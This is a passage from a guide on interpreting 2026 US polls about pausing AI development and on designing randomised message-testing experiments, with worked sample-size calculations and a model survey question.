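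Participants' comments show conditions and reasons that don't appear in a poll's percentages. Many people would have supported a worldwide pause but opposed one in the United States alone. One supporter didn't believe that AI could cause extinction, and wanted a pause because data centres contribute to climate change.

### The pace of AI and the party gap

Polls about the pace of AI development are more common than polls about a pause. Here are the results by party for four of the polls Hendrix compares. Quinnipiac didn't publish a party breakdown for its question.

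| Poll in 2026 | View | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 60% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | Companies should stop or slow down | 55% | 68% | 58% | 41% |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | Not reported | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 74% | 59% |

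A good single figure to quote is AP-NORC's finding that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast. Only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. The 2,140 participants came from a probability-based panel, which means that the pollster selected its members at random instead of relying on volunteers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

Most Republicans told three of the pollsters that AI was moving too fast, but only 41 per cent told CBS that companies should stop or slow down. Other differences between the polls may explain this, but people can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting companies to slow down, just as a driver can think traffic on her street is too fast and still oppose a lower speed limit. Writers therefore shouldn't report "too fast" answers as support for a slowdown, let alone a pause.

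The parties have also moved apart. At the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By October the figures were 82 and 59 per cent, widening the gap from 5 points to 23. Between June and October, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and Democrats made his resistance to AI regulation an election issue. Many people probably followed their party, although the October figures cover only registered voters, which may explain some of the change. Majorities in both parties still think AI is moving too fast, but views now differ substantially by party.

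Some of the variation between polls comes from how they treat people with no opinion. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57 per cent thought AI was moving too fast and 15 per cent were not sure. Among people who had an opinion, the share who thought it was moving too fast was 67 per cent (57 out of 85). Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose an answer, and the equivalent figure there is 65 per cent. The two polls' headline figures are 7 points apart, but the figures for people with an opinion differ by only 2 points.

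*Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) reports an April poll for Politico in which only 44 per cent said AI was developing too quickly, which is below Hendrix's range of 55 to 77 per cent. His range therefore describes the five polls he chose, not every poll of the year.

Polls reported by an advocate also need careful reading. Krueger, who wants an indefinite moratorium, writes that Americans "of all political stripes" favour a pause. He links to September polls by the Wall Street Journal and Politico but gives no percentage or question from either, so a reader can't tell what kind of pause people supported. He also writes that most Americans, "including 70 percent of Democrats", would support a pause by American companies alone until Congress acts, but he doesn't give the figure for Republicans. When a writer reports only the most supportive group,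 the figures for the others are worth looking up.

### When a pause has a price

Politico's September poll also had a less convenient result for Krueger. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead.

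Other polls that mention a trade-off have found large majorities for caution, mostly because the trade-off was easy to accept. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77 per cent (a separate result from Quinnipiac's 77 per cent) wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs come later. The alternative was for companies to develop it quickly and make mistakes, which few people want. The two answers add up to 100 per cent, so the poll recorded nobody as undecided or content with the current pace.

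In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach that manages AI's risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes this as broad support for careful development. But voters could choose the careful approach and still hope to stay ahead, without accepting that China might win.

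Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of respondents would make AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That wording is a weak test of support, because 77 per cent of the same respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway. To test how firm support is, a pollster has to mention something that supporters would be sorry to lose.

A question about the lead over other countries is a better test of support for safety measures. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October poll of 1,005 likely voters by Inquire, a firm run by a Republican pollster. In both states, 67 per cent wanted the United States to pass "reasonable" safety measures even if it was not always first in the AI race. About a quarter preferred to put innovation first, with fewer rules. Among Republicans the margin was narrower,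 at 50 to 39 per cent in Iowa and 56 to 38 in Ohio. The wording still favoured safety, because it is hard to oppose "reasonable" measures and "not always first" sounds milder than "behind China". Inquire's memo doesn't disclose who paid for the poll.

AP-NORC instead asked people to rate several priorities separately. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). These ratings show which aim more people consider important, but not which they would choose if they couldn't have both.

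### The 68 per cent for the Sanders–Casar bill

In September, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that more than two-thirds of voters agreed with Sanders and Casar's proposal. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, had polled more than 1,300 likely voters, and 68 per cent agreed.

Data for Progress published the 68 per cent figure the week after Sanders and Casar announced their plan, and about two weeks before they introduced the bill. Voters were judging an early description, and the sponsors later changed the definition of superintelligence, so it is inaccurate to write that "68 per cent support the bill". It is better to write that "68 per cent supported the plan when Sanders and Casar announced it".

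The plan also included both a ban and a pause, so a voter who liked the pause but not the ban could not show this by supporting or opposing the plan. Campaigners therefore can't use the 68 per cent as the level of support for either policy on its own.

Before quoting the figure, a writer should find out who paid for the poll and read the full questionnaire. The writer should check whether the question mentioned Sanders, whose name attracts some voters and repels others, and whether it mentioned prison sentences, delays to new medicines or competition from China. A high figure means much more if voters heard an argument against the plan. A writer who can't find these details can still report the poll, but should attribute the result to Data for Progress and not treat it as approval of terms that voters may never have heard.

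Polls have found similar levels of support for very different proposals. In 2023, 69 per cent supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67 per cent of 1,509 adults in summer 2025 favoured pausing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. A year later, 68 per cent supported a plan that included a permanent ban. Many people were probably responding to the general idea of being careful with AI rather than to the terms of each proposal, although opinion may have hardened and the polls differed in many ways. Both the YouGov and the Verasight questions also mentioned experts or leaders who wanted a pause and nobody who opposed one.

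### Agreeing, and deciding on the spot

Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Some people agree to be polite, and others because it is quicker than thinking of an objection. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, reports how 1,007 likely voters responded to three statements about controlling AI. Of these voters, 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, 84 per cent wanted Congress to ensure that somebody addresses the risk of losing control, and 82 per cent said companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that people can control it.

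Such high and similar figures may reflect a real consensus, but some people may be agreeing out of habit. A pollster could test this by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement, for example that companies should be free to build smarter-than-human AI without first showing that people can control it. If 82 per cent agreed with the original and 40 per cent with the opposite, at least 22 per cent of people would agree with both. A simpler method is to offer a choice between positions, as CBS and Quinnipiac did. Agreement bias does not guarantee a majority, though, since most of the Prolific respondents who took a side rejected the statement about pausing AI research.

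Many people also form their opinion while they are answering. Rethink Priorities warned that, on such a new and complicated subject, pollsters might collect "pseudo-opinions" instead of meaningful attitudes. Early in YouGov's April 2023 poll, for example, 43 per cent of people were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later in the same poll, 46 per cent were concerned that AI would end it, and 66 per cent that nuclear weapons would. Anyone who is concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also be concerned that humanity will end. YouGov's explanation is that mentioning a specific cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned.

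How a poll describes AI can also affect the answers. In January 2023, only 9 per cent of Americans told Monmouth University that AI would do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48 per cent. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile, and Rethink Priorities offered a wider choice of answers. It says the cause of the difference isn't clear, but a fivefold rise in optimism within three months is hard to believe.

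An opinion formed on the spot can still reflect a lasting attitude. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and someone who distrusts them will tend to favour caution however a pollster phrases the question. That may be why polls repeatedly find that more people think AI is moving too fast than think the pace is right. Support for a particular law is likely to be less stable, because people know little about its terms until somebody tells them.

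### Wide support and low salience

In the poll that Jain reported, a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to end humanity and still didn't put it among their top two issues. The events of September don't seem to have changed this much. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll of 1,502 registered voters that month. Half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues voters cared about. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat. It would probably prefer to find that voters care a great deal about AI, which makes the low ranking more believable.

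These answers are consistent, because people can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without giving anything up, while ranking issues forces them to choose. The word "concerned" also covers a wide range of feelings. In the month when 46 per cent told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72 per cent worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives.

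People may also doubt that their vote would help. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, while 39 per cent thought neither party would do a good job. Voters who think neither party would handle AI well have little reason to choose between them on this issue.

Some pollsters try to measure salience by asking whether a policy would make people more likely to vote for a candidate. More than 7 in 10 voters in Iowa and Ohio told Inquire that they would be more likely to support a Senate candidate who backed AI safety measures. But people can say this about every policy they like, including ones they will forget by election day. A ranking of issues is more informative, especially if the pollster asks for it before mentioning AI.

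### What the November elections show

Krueger thinks people did vote on AI in the midterm elections of November 2026. Of 41 ballot measures related to data centres, 40 went against the industry. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after a campaign focused on an immediate moratorium on building data centres. Governor Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, who had looked vulnerable, also called for a moratorium and won. Krueger concludes that voters "want a pause on AI development itself".

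The ballot measures are stronger evidence than a poll in one respect, because people who vote on a measure know that the result may become law. Losing 40 out of 41 is far too one-sided to be chance. The measures show that an issue connected with AI can matter to voters when it affects their local area, even if AI in general comes last on a list.

But the measures were about data centres, which people oppose because of electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of land. They would have some of the same objections to a steelworks. Stanciuc cites an October poll in which 71 per cent of people said they would oppose a data centre near their home. That doesn't necessarily mean they oppose AI, since plenty of people oppose a new runway near their home but still fly on holiday.

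Neither a construction moratorium nor a pause on training would stop the activity that the other targets. A voter who worries about her electricity bill might therefore want the moratorium but have no interest in the pause, while someone who fears superintelligence might want the reverse.

The two governors' races are weaker evidence than the measures, because voters choose a governor for many reasons and Krueger picked two examples that suit his argument. A fairer test would compare the results of every candidate who took a position on data centres with those of similar candidates who didn't.

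Krueger may still be right that dislike of AI itself contributed to the votes against data centres, and the polls on pace make this plausible. Asking voters for their reasons would provide better evidence, and a ballot measure on training more powerful models would provide even better evidence. Until then, a headline can accurately report that voters rejected data centres, but not that they backed an AI pause.

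Krueger quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants a pause on advanced AI development at the top of the Democratic agenda. Politicians' beliefs about what voters want can affect policy even when those beliefs are wrong, which is another reason to report poll results carefully.

### A model question

A good question describes one proposal, includes a real cost and makes it easy to say no. Here is one for an invented law:

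> Some people support the following proposal and others oppose it. A law would stop US companies from training AI models more powerful than today's best ones. Companies could keep offering the models they have now. The restriction would last until a new government agency had written safety rules, which could take several years. Supporters say this would reduce the risk of losing control of AI and give society time to prepare. Opponents say it would delay new medicines and could let China take the lead. Do you support or oppose this law, or haven't you thought about it enough to say?

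The pollster should then ask people who answer "support" or "oppose" whether they feel strongly. The question is about 100 words, which is long for a telephone poll, and it measures what people think after a short briefing rather than what they thought beforehand. To measure both, the pollster can give a random half of the sample a version without the two sentences of arguments. Another random split could remove the sentence about how long the stop would last, which would help to settle what the Quinnipiac and CBS polls leave open. The pollster should ask people to rank the issues they care about before asking these questions, because thinking about AI for even a minute could lead them to rank it higher.

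| Phrase | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Some people support the following proposal and others oppose it" | Makes either answer acceptable, without the name of an expert or politician to sway people |
| "A law would stop" | Makes clear that the stop is compulsory, and avoids "pause", which may sound short |
| "US companies" | Tells people whom the law would bind |
| "training AI models more powerful than today's best ones" | Limits the stop to one activity, where "AI research" could mean almost anything |
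| "could keep offering the models they have now" | Prevents people from thinking that they would lose the tools they use |
| "until a new government agency had written safety rules" | Tells people what would end the stop |
| "which could take several years" | Prevents people from assuming that it would last six months |
| "Supporters say", "Opponents say" | Gives each side two arguments of similar length, in an order that the pollster should vary at random |
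| "delay new medicines and could let China take the lead" | Mentions costs that supporters of the law would also regret |
| "support or oppose" | Avoids a statement that people might agree with out of habit |
| "haven't thought about it enough to say" | Lets people without an opinion say so, instead of inventing one |

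## Testing a message before using it

Campaigners and teachers who want to know how a text will affect readers need a message test, a study that measures how people respond to one or more messages, with or without a control group. Pollsters, by contrast, want to record opinions without changing them.

Professional experience is a poor substitute for testing a message. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups to predict how well 172 messages on 21 issues would work. The practitioners did no better than laypeople, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

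General theories don't help much either. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 Americans. An advertisement's tone, speaker, emotion and use of facts explained very little of how well it worked, and the features that seemed to work in 2018 did not work in comparable races in 2020. Advice about theme and tone can therefore suggest what to write, but it can't show which draft will work.

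### What four designs can show

| Design | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Focus group with dials | Which sentences do people like, and what do they misunderstand? | Whether anyone thinks differently afterwards |
| Forced ranking | Which of these messages do people find most compelling? | Whether any of them changes minds |
| Before-and-after survey | Did people's answers change after they saw the message? | Whether the message caused the change |
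| Randomised experiment with a control group | How much did the message change people's answers? | Whether people would notice the message in ordinary life |

Political campaigns have usually shown their advertisements to a small focus group and then followed their instincts, according to *Deep data—and big money—are driving a new era in political advertising* (Lempinen, 2024). Focus groups are good for finding mistakes that nobody expected. For example, a participant might ask whether a pause would switch off her phone's assistant, a confusion that a questionnaire might never reveal. But small groups turning dials, as in the Engagious tests, can't show how much a script would change public opinion.

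A forced ranking, like the Seismic test of 18 messages, can include many more people, but it still measures what they think of the messages. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, shows that these opinions can be misleading. In two preliminary tests, people rated several messages as more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then randomly assigned people to read one of four messages, a standard public health message or nothing. All four messages made people more willing to take precautions than those who read nothing, but none consistently did better than the standard message. An appeal to reciprocity seemed more effective at first, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment about two weeks later.

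Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, also warn that the messages people rate as persuasive are rarely the ones that persuade. They criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings to assess how persuasive its o1 model was.

A before-and-after survey measures a change in people's opinions. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, asked 300 Americans whether AI labs should pause training systems more capable than GPT-4 for at least six months. Each person then read or watched one news item about AI's dangers and answered again. The average share who said yes rose from 24 to 39 per cent.

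The news items may not have caused all of that rise. People answering a question for the second time may think harder, or guess that the researchers expect a different answer. If a control group had watched a cookery video instead and its share had risen from 24 to 30 per cent, the news items would account for only 9 of the 15 points. Each item was also shown to only 50 people, too few to tell whether CNN's interview worked better than an article in Time. A reader of the study added that volunteers on Prolific, the website that supplied the participants, are more liberal and better educated than Americans in general.

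Asking people whether a message changed their views is an even weaker test. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 people one of four short texts on AI risk and then asked how it had affected their concern. Three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more concerned", one was "no change" and one was "less concerned", which may have suggested that concern was the normal response. Seventy-nine per cent of participants chose one of the three "more concerned" answers. Twenty of the 100 were Wilson's friends and family. A story about gradually losing control of AI had the highest average score, but the differences between the texts weren't statistically significant.

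Only random assignment can isolate the effect of a message or of a poll question's wording. The control group shows what people would have said without the message. In the AI Impacts survey, the music argument served as the control.

### An experiment on three descriptions of a pause

Suppose a group wants to know how the wording of a pause proposal affects people. It could use the invented law from the model poll question. Each participant reads one of four texts, chosen at random by the survey software:

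| Group | Key sentences |
|---|---|
| Bare "pause" | Congress is considering a pause on AI. |
| Full description | Congress is considering a law that would stop US companies from training AI models more powerful than today's best ones. Companies could keep offering the models they have now. The restriction would end when a new government agency had written safety rules, which could take several years. |
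| "Halt" | Congress is considering a halt to AI development. |
| Control | Congress is considering new rules on food labels. |

The writer should add neutral sentences about how Congress works to the shorter versions, so that all four texts take about the same time to read. Otherwise the full description might do better or worse because it is longer. The control group needs a text for the same reason. Chen and colleagues showed theirs a video on an unrelated subject.

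After the text, the three groups that read about AI first answer questions about understanding, while the control group goes straight to the question about concern.

1. What would the law stop?
2. What could companies continue to do?
3. When would the restriction end?

Each question has one correct answer, several wrong ones and "I'm not sure". The last option matters because people whose message says only "pause" can't know when it would end, so they are right to be unsure. Somebody who confidently answers "after six months" has acquired a false belief, so the researchers should count wrong answers separately from unsure ones. They could also ask people to describe the law in their own words, which would reveal mistakes that the multiple-choice answers don't include.

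The next questions measure credibility ("How accurate do you think this text is?"), concern about advanced AI, and support for the law. Finally, everybody, including the control group, reads the full description and answers the question about support, most of them for the second time. This shows how much of the support produced by a message remains once people know the law's terms. It also corrects false impressions created by the experiment, and the researchers can then tell participants that the law is fictional.

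The questions about understanding come before the question about support because people who have already declared their support may adjust their account of the law to justify it. However, answering three questions about the law's terms makes people think harder than they would after glancing at a headline. A large study could ask a random half of the participants about support first and compare the two groups' answers.

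The experiment can measure attitudes or intentions instead of whether people sign petitions. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes (2021)* compared results from 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A message that is better at changing attitudes is therefore probably better at changing behaviour too. But a survey of attitudes is a poor way to predict how many people will act.

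### How many people it takes

Suppose 50 per cent of one group supports the law, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 55 per cent in another. They have to choose how often they are willing to be wrong. By convention, they accept a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference if it exists. The second figure is the experiment's power. Select Statistics, a British consultancy, gives this formula for the number of people in each group:

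n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.50 and 0.55. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Putting in the numbers:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

Four groups of that size make 6,240 people. Wilson paid about $126 for 80 participants who spent roughly three minutes each. At that price the experiment would cost about $9,800, and a longer questionnaire would cost more.

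The difference is squared in the formula, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people:

| Rise to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 385 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% to 53% | 4,350 |
| 50% to 51% | 39,200 |

As a check on the first row, *MRC CBU's Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, a table from a Cambridge research unit, gives 389 people per group. With 300 people per group, researchers could reliably detect a rise of about 11 points or more. A smaller study can still produce a statistically significant result, but it will often miss real effects and tend to exaggerate the ones it finds.

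Differences between finished messages are often very small. Hewitt and colleagues found that the average campaign advertisement changed voting intentions by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 in the 2020 presidential race. Advertisements were commonly 50 per cent more or less persuasive than average, but where the average is 1.2 points, that is a difference of 0.6 points, too little for a small charity to detect. People's views on a new subject like a pause may be easier to change than their voting intentions. Even so, a charity that tests two good drafts on 300 people each probably won't be able to tell which is more persuasive, and it can then choose the clearer one.

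Understanding is much cheaper to test than support, because clear and unclear texts can differ greatly in how many readers understand them. If 20 per cent of readers of one text and 40 per cent of readers of another know when the restriction would end, about 80 people per group are enough to detect the difference. An organisation with a budget of a few hundred dollars can therefore test whether people understand its text, even though it can't measure small changes in support.

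### Faults that more participants won't fix

The Oxford study of fear and hope used only one article for each tone, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't have fixed. Researchers can avoid it by writing several versions of each description and assigning those at random too. O'Keefe also advises researchers to define a type of message by what the text contains, not by its effect. For example, they could define a type as texts that call the law a halt. If they defined it as texts that alarm people, a text that failed to alarm anyone would no longer count, and the theory that alarming texts work would be almost impossible to disprove.

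Testing many outcomes also makes false positives more likely. Four groups make six pairs, so four outcomes would allow up to 24 comparisons. If the texts had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 per cent. Before collecting data, the researchers should write down which comparison matters most, for example support after the bare "pause" against support after the full description. They can report the others as leads for a later study. If three comparisons matter equally, a simple correction is to divide the 5 per cent threshold by three, which raises the number of people needed in each group from 1,560 to about 2,080.

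Researchers also worry that participants will guess the purpose of a study and give the answers they think are wanted. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this by repeating five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 people and telling a random part of the sample what the researchers expected to find. This didn't change the results, though paying people to answer as the researchers hoped sometimes did. In their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) also conclude that the danger appears limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. These findings are less reassuring for before-and-after surveys, because people who see the same question before and after a message can easily work out why it is being asked.

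People may fail to help partly because they aren't reading carefully. In *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention (2019)*, Gaurav Sood points out that telling people the hypothesis often made them only slightly more likely to identify it afterwards. In most comparisons on one survey platform, the share who identified it rose by 10 percentage points or less. Some participants in the pause experiment will also skip the text, and researchers will be able to identify them from the comprehension questions. Excluding them at that stage would be a mistake, because one text may be duller than another and lose more readers. The researchers should screen for attention before anyone sees a text, and then keep everyone who passes.

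### What is left after five weeks

Most message tests measure opinions within minutes of showing the message, but a voter may read an article in September and vote in November. Chen and colleagues assigned 5,198 people to talk with a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate for college, watch a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or watch an unrelated video. They surveyed the participants again five weeks later, and 3,412 responded.

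| Effect on a five-point scale | At once | After five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.363 | 0.206 |
| Teacher's video | 0.349 | 0.196 |

A little over half of the effect remained in both cases. Other effects disappear altogether, as Battiston and colleagues found after about two months.

Everyone in the pause experiment has read the full description by the end, so a follow-up would require a change to the design. The researchers could withhold the description from a random half of each group and question those people again five weeks later. They would also need many more participants. If a 5-point gain faded to 3, detecting the remaining 3 points would take 4,350 people per group, and if a third dropped out, as in the college study, about 6,600 per group would have to start. Few campaigns can afford that. The cheaper course is to assume that at least half of any immediate gain will be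 gone within a couple of months, and plan to repeat the message.

### When opponents reply

Participants in most experiments hear only one side, but outside the laboratory opponents reply. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) describe work by Chong and Druckman (2010), who showed people competing frames at different times. The earlier arguments tended to fade from memory, so people typically gave more weight to the latest one, although this depended on how they processed information. A campaign that stops after its first message could therefore lose most of its advantage to a critic who speaks a week before the vote.

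Druckman and colleagues got a very different result when they let people choose what to read about health care policy. People held on to the opinion they had formed from the first frame they saw and rejected later ones. The researchers attribute this to people looking for information that suited what they already thought. Which result applies to messages about a pause probably depends on the audience. People who follow AI news choose what to read next, so the first description they see may last. Those who only see what appears on television are more likely to be influenced by the most recent description.

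*Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, which combined many experiments, found that evidence a policy doesn't work lowers support about as much as evidence it works raises it. If supporters say a pause would reduce the risk, opponents could therefore cancel the whole effect by replying that China would carry on, even if their argument is no better.

To test this, the researchers could show a random half of each group a reply that a serious critic would give, such as that a pause would delay new medicines, and then ask everyone whether they support the proposal. The bare "pause" might lose more support than the full description, because the critic can tell people who read only "pause" that the law could last for years, which the full description already says. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI. The test would be expensive, because finding out whether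 a reply hurts one description more than the other takes about four times as many people as finding a difference of the same size between the descriptions themselves.

### When to drop a message

Here are some invented results for the experiment with 1,560 people in each group:

| Text | Believed something false about the law | Supported it at first | Supported it after reading the full description |
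|---|---|---|---|
| Bare "pause" | 40% | 62% | 54% |
| Full description | 15% | 55% | 55% |
| "Halt" | 70% | 41% | 52% |
| Control | Not asked | Not asked | 55% |

The bare "pause" won 7 points more initial support than the full description, but its readers were more often wrong about the law, and the lead disappeared when they learned the terms. A campaigner who looked only at initial support would miss both problems. A campaign group should drop any message that gains support by lowering understanding, and should adopt that rule before seeing the results, when nobody yet has a favourite to defend. The same rule would stop an opponent from using "halt", which lowered support for the law by 14 points, mainly by making people believe the law would do more than it would.

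A caption has no room for the full description, so a fair test compares texts of the same length. "Congress is considering a pause on training more powerful AI until safety rules exist" would fit almost anywhere that "a pause on AI" fits. If the longer wording leaves fewer people with false beliefs, it should replace the shorter phrase, even if it somewhat reduces support for a pause.

Sometimes a message will lower people's understanding, but those it wins over will continue to support the proposal after seeing the full description. The campaign should still drop the message. The accurate text would probably have won over just as many people.
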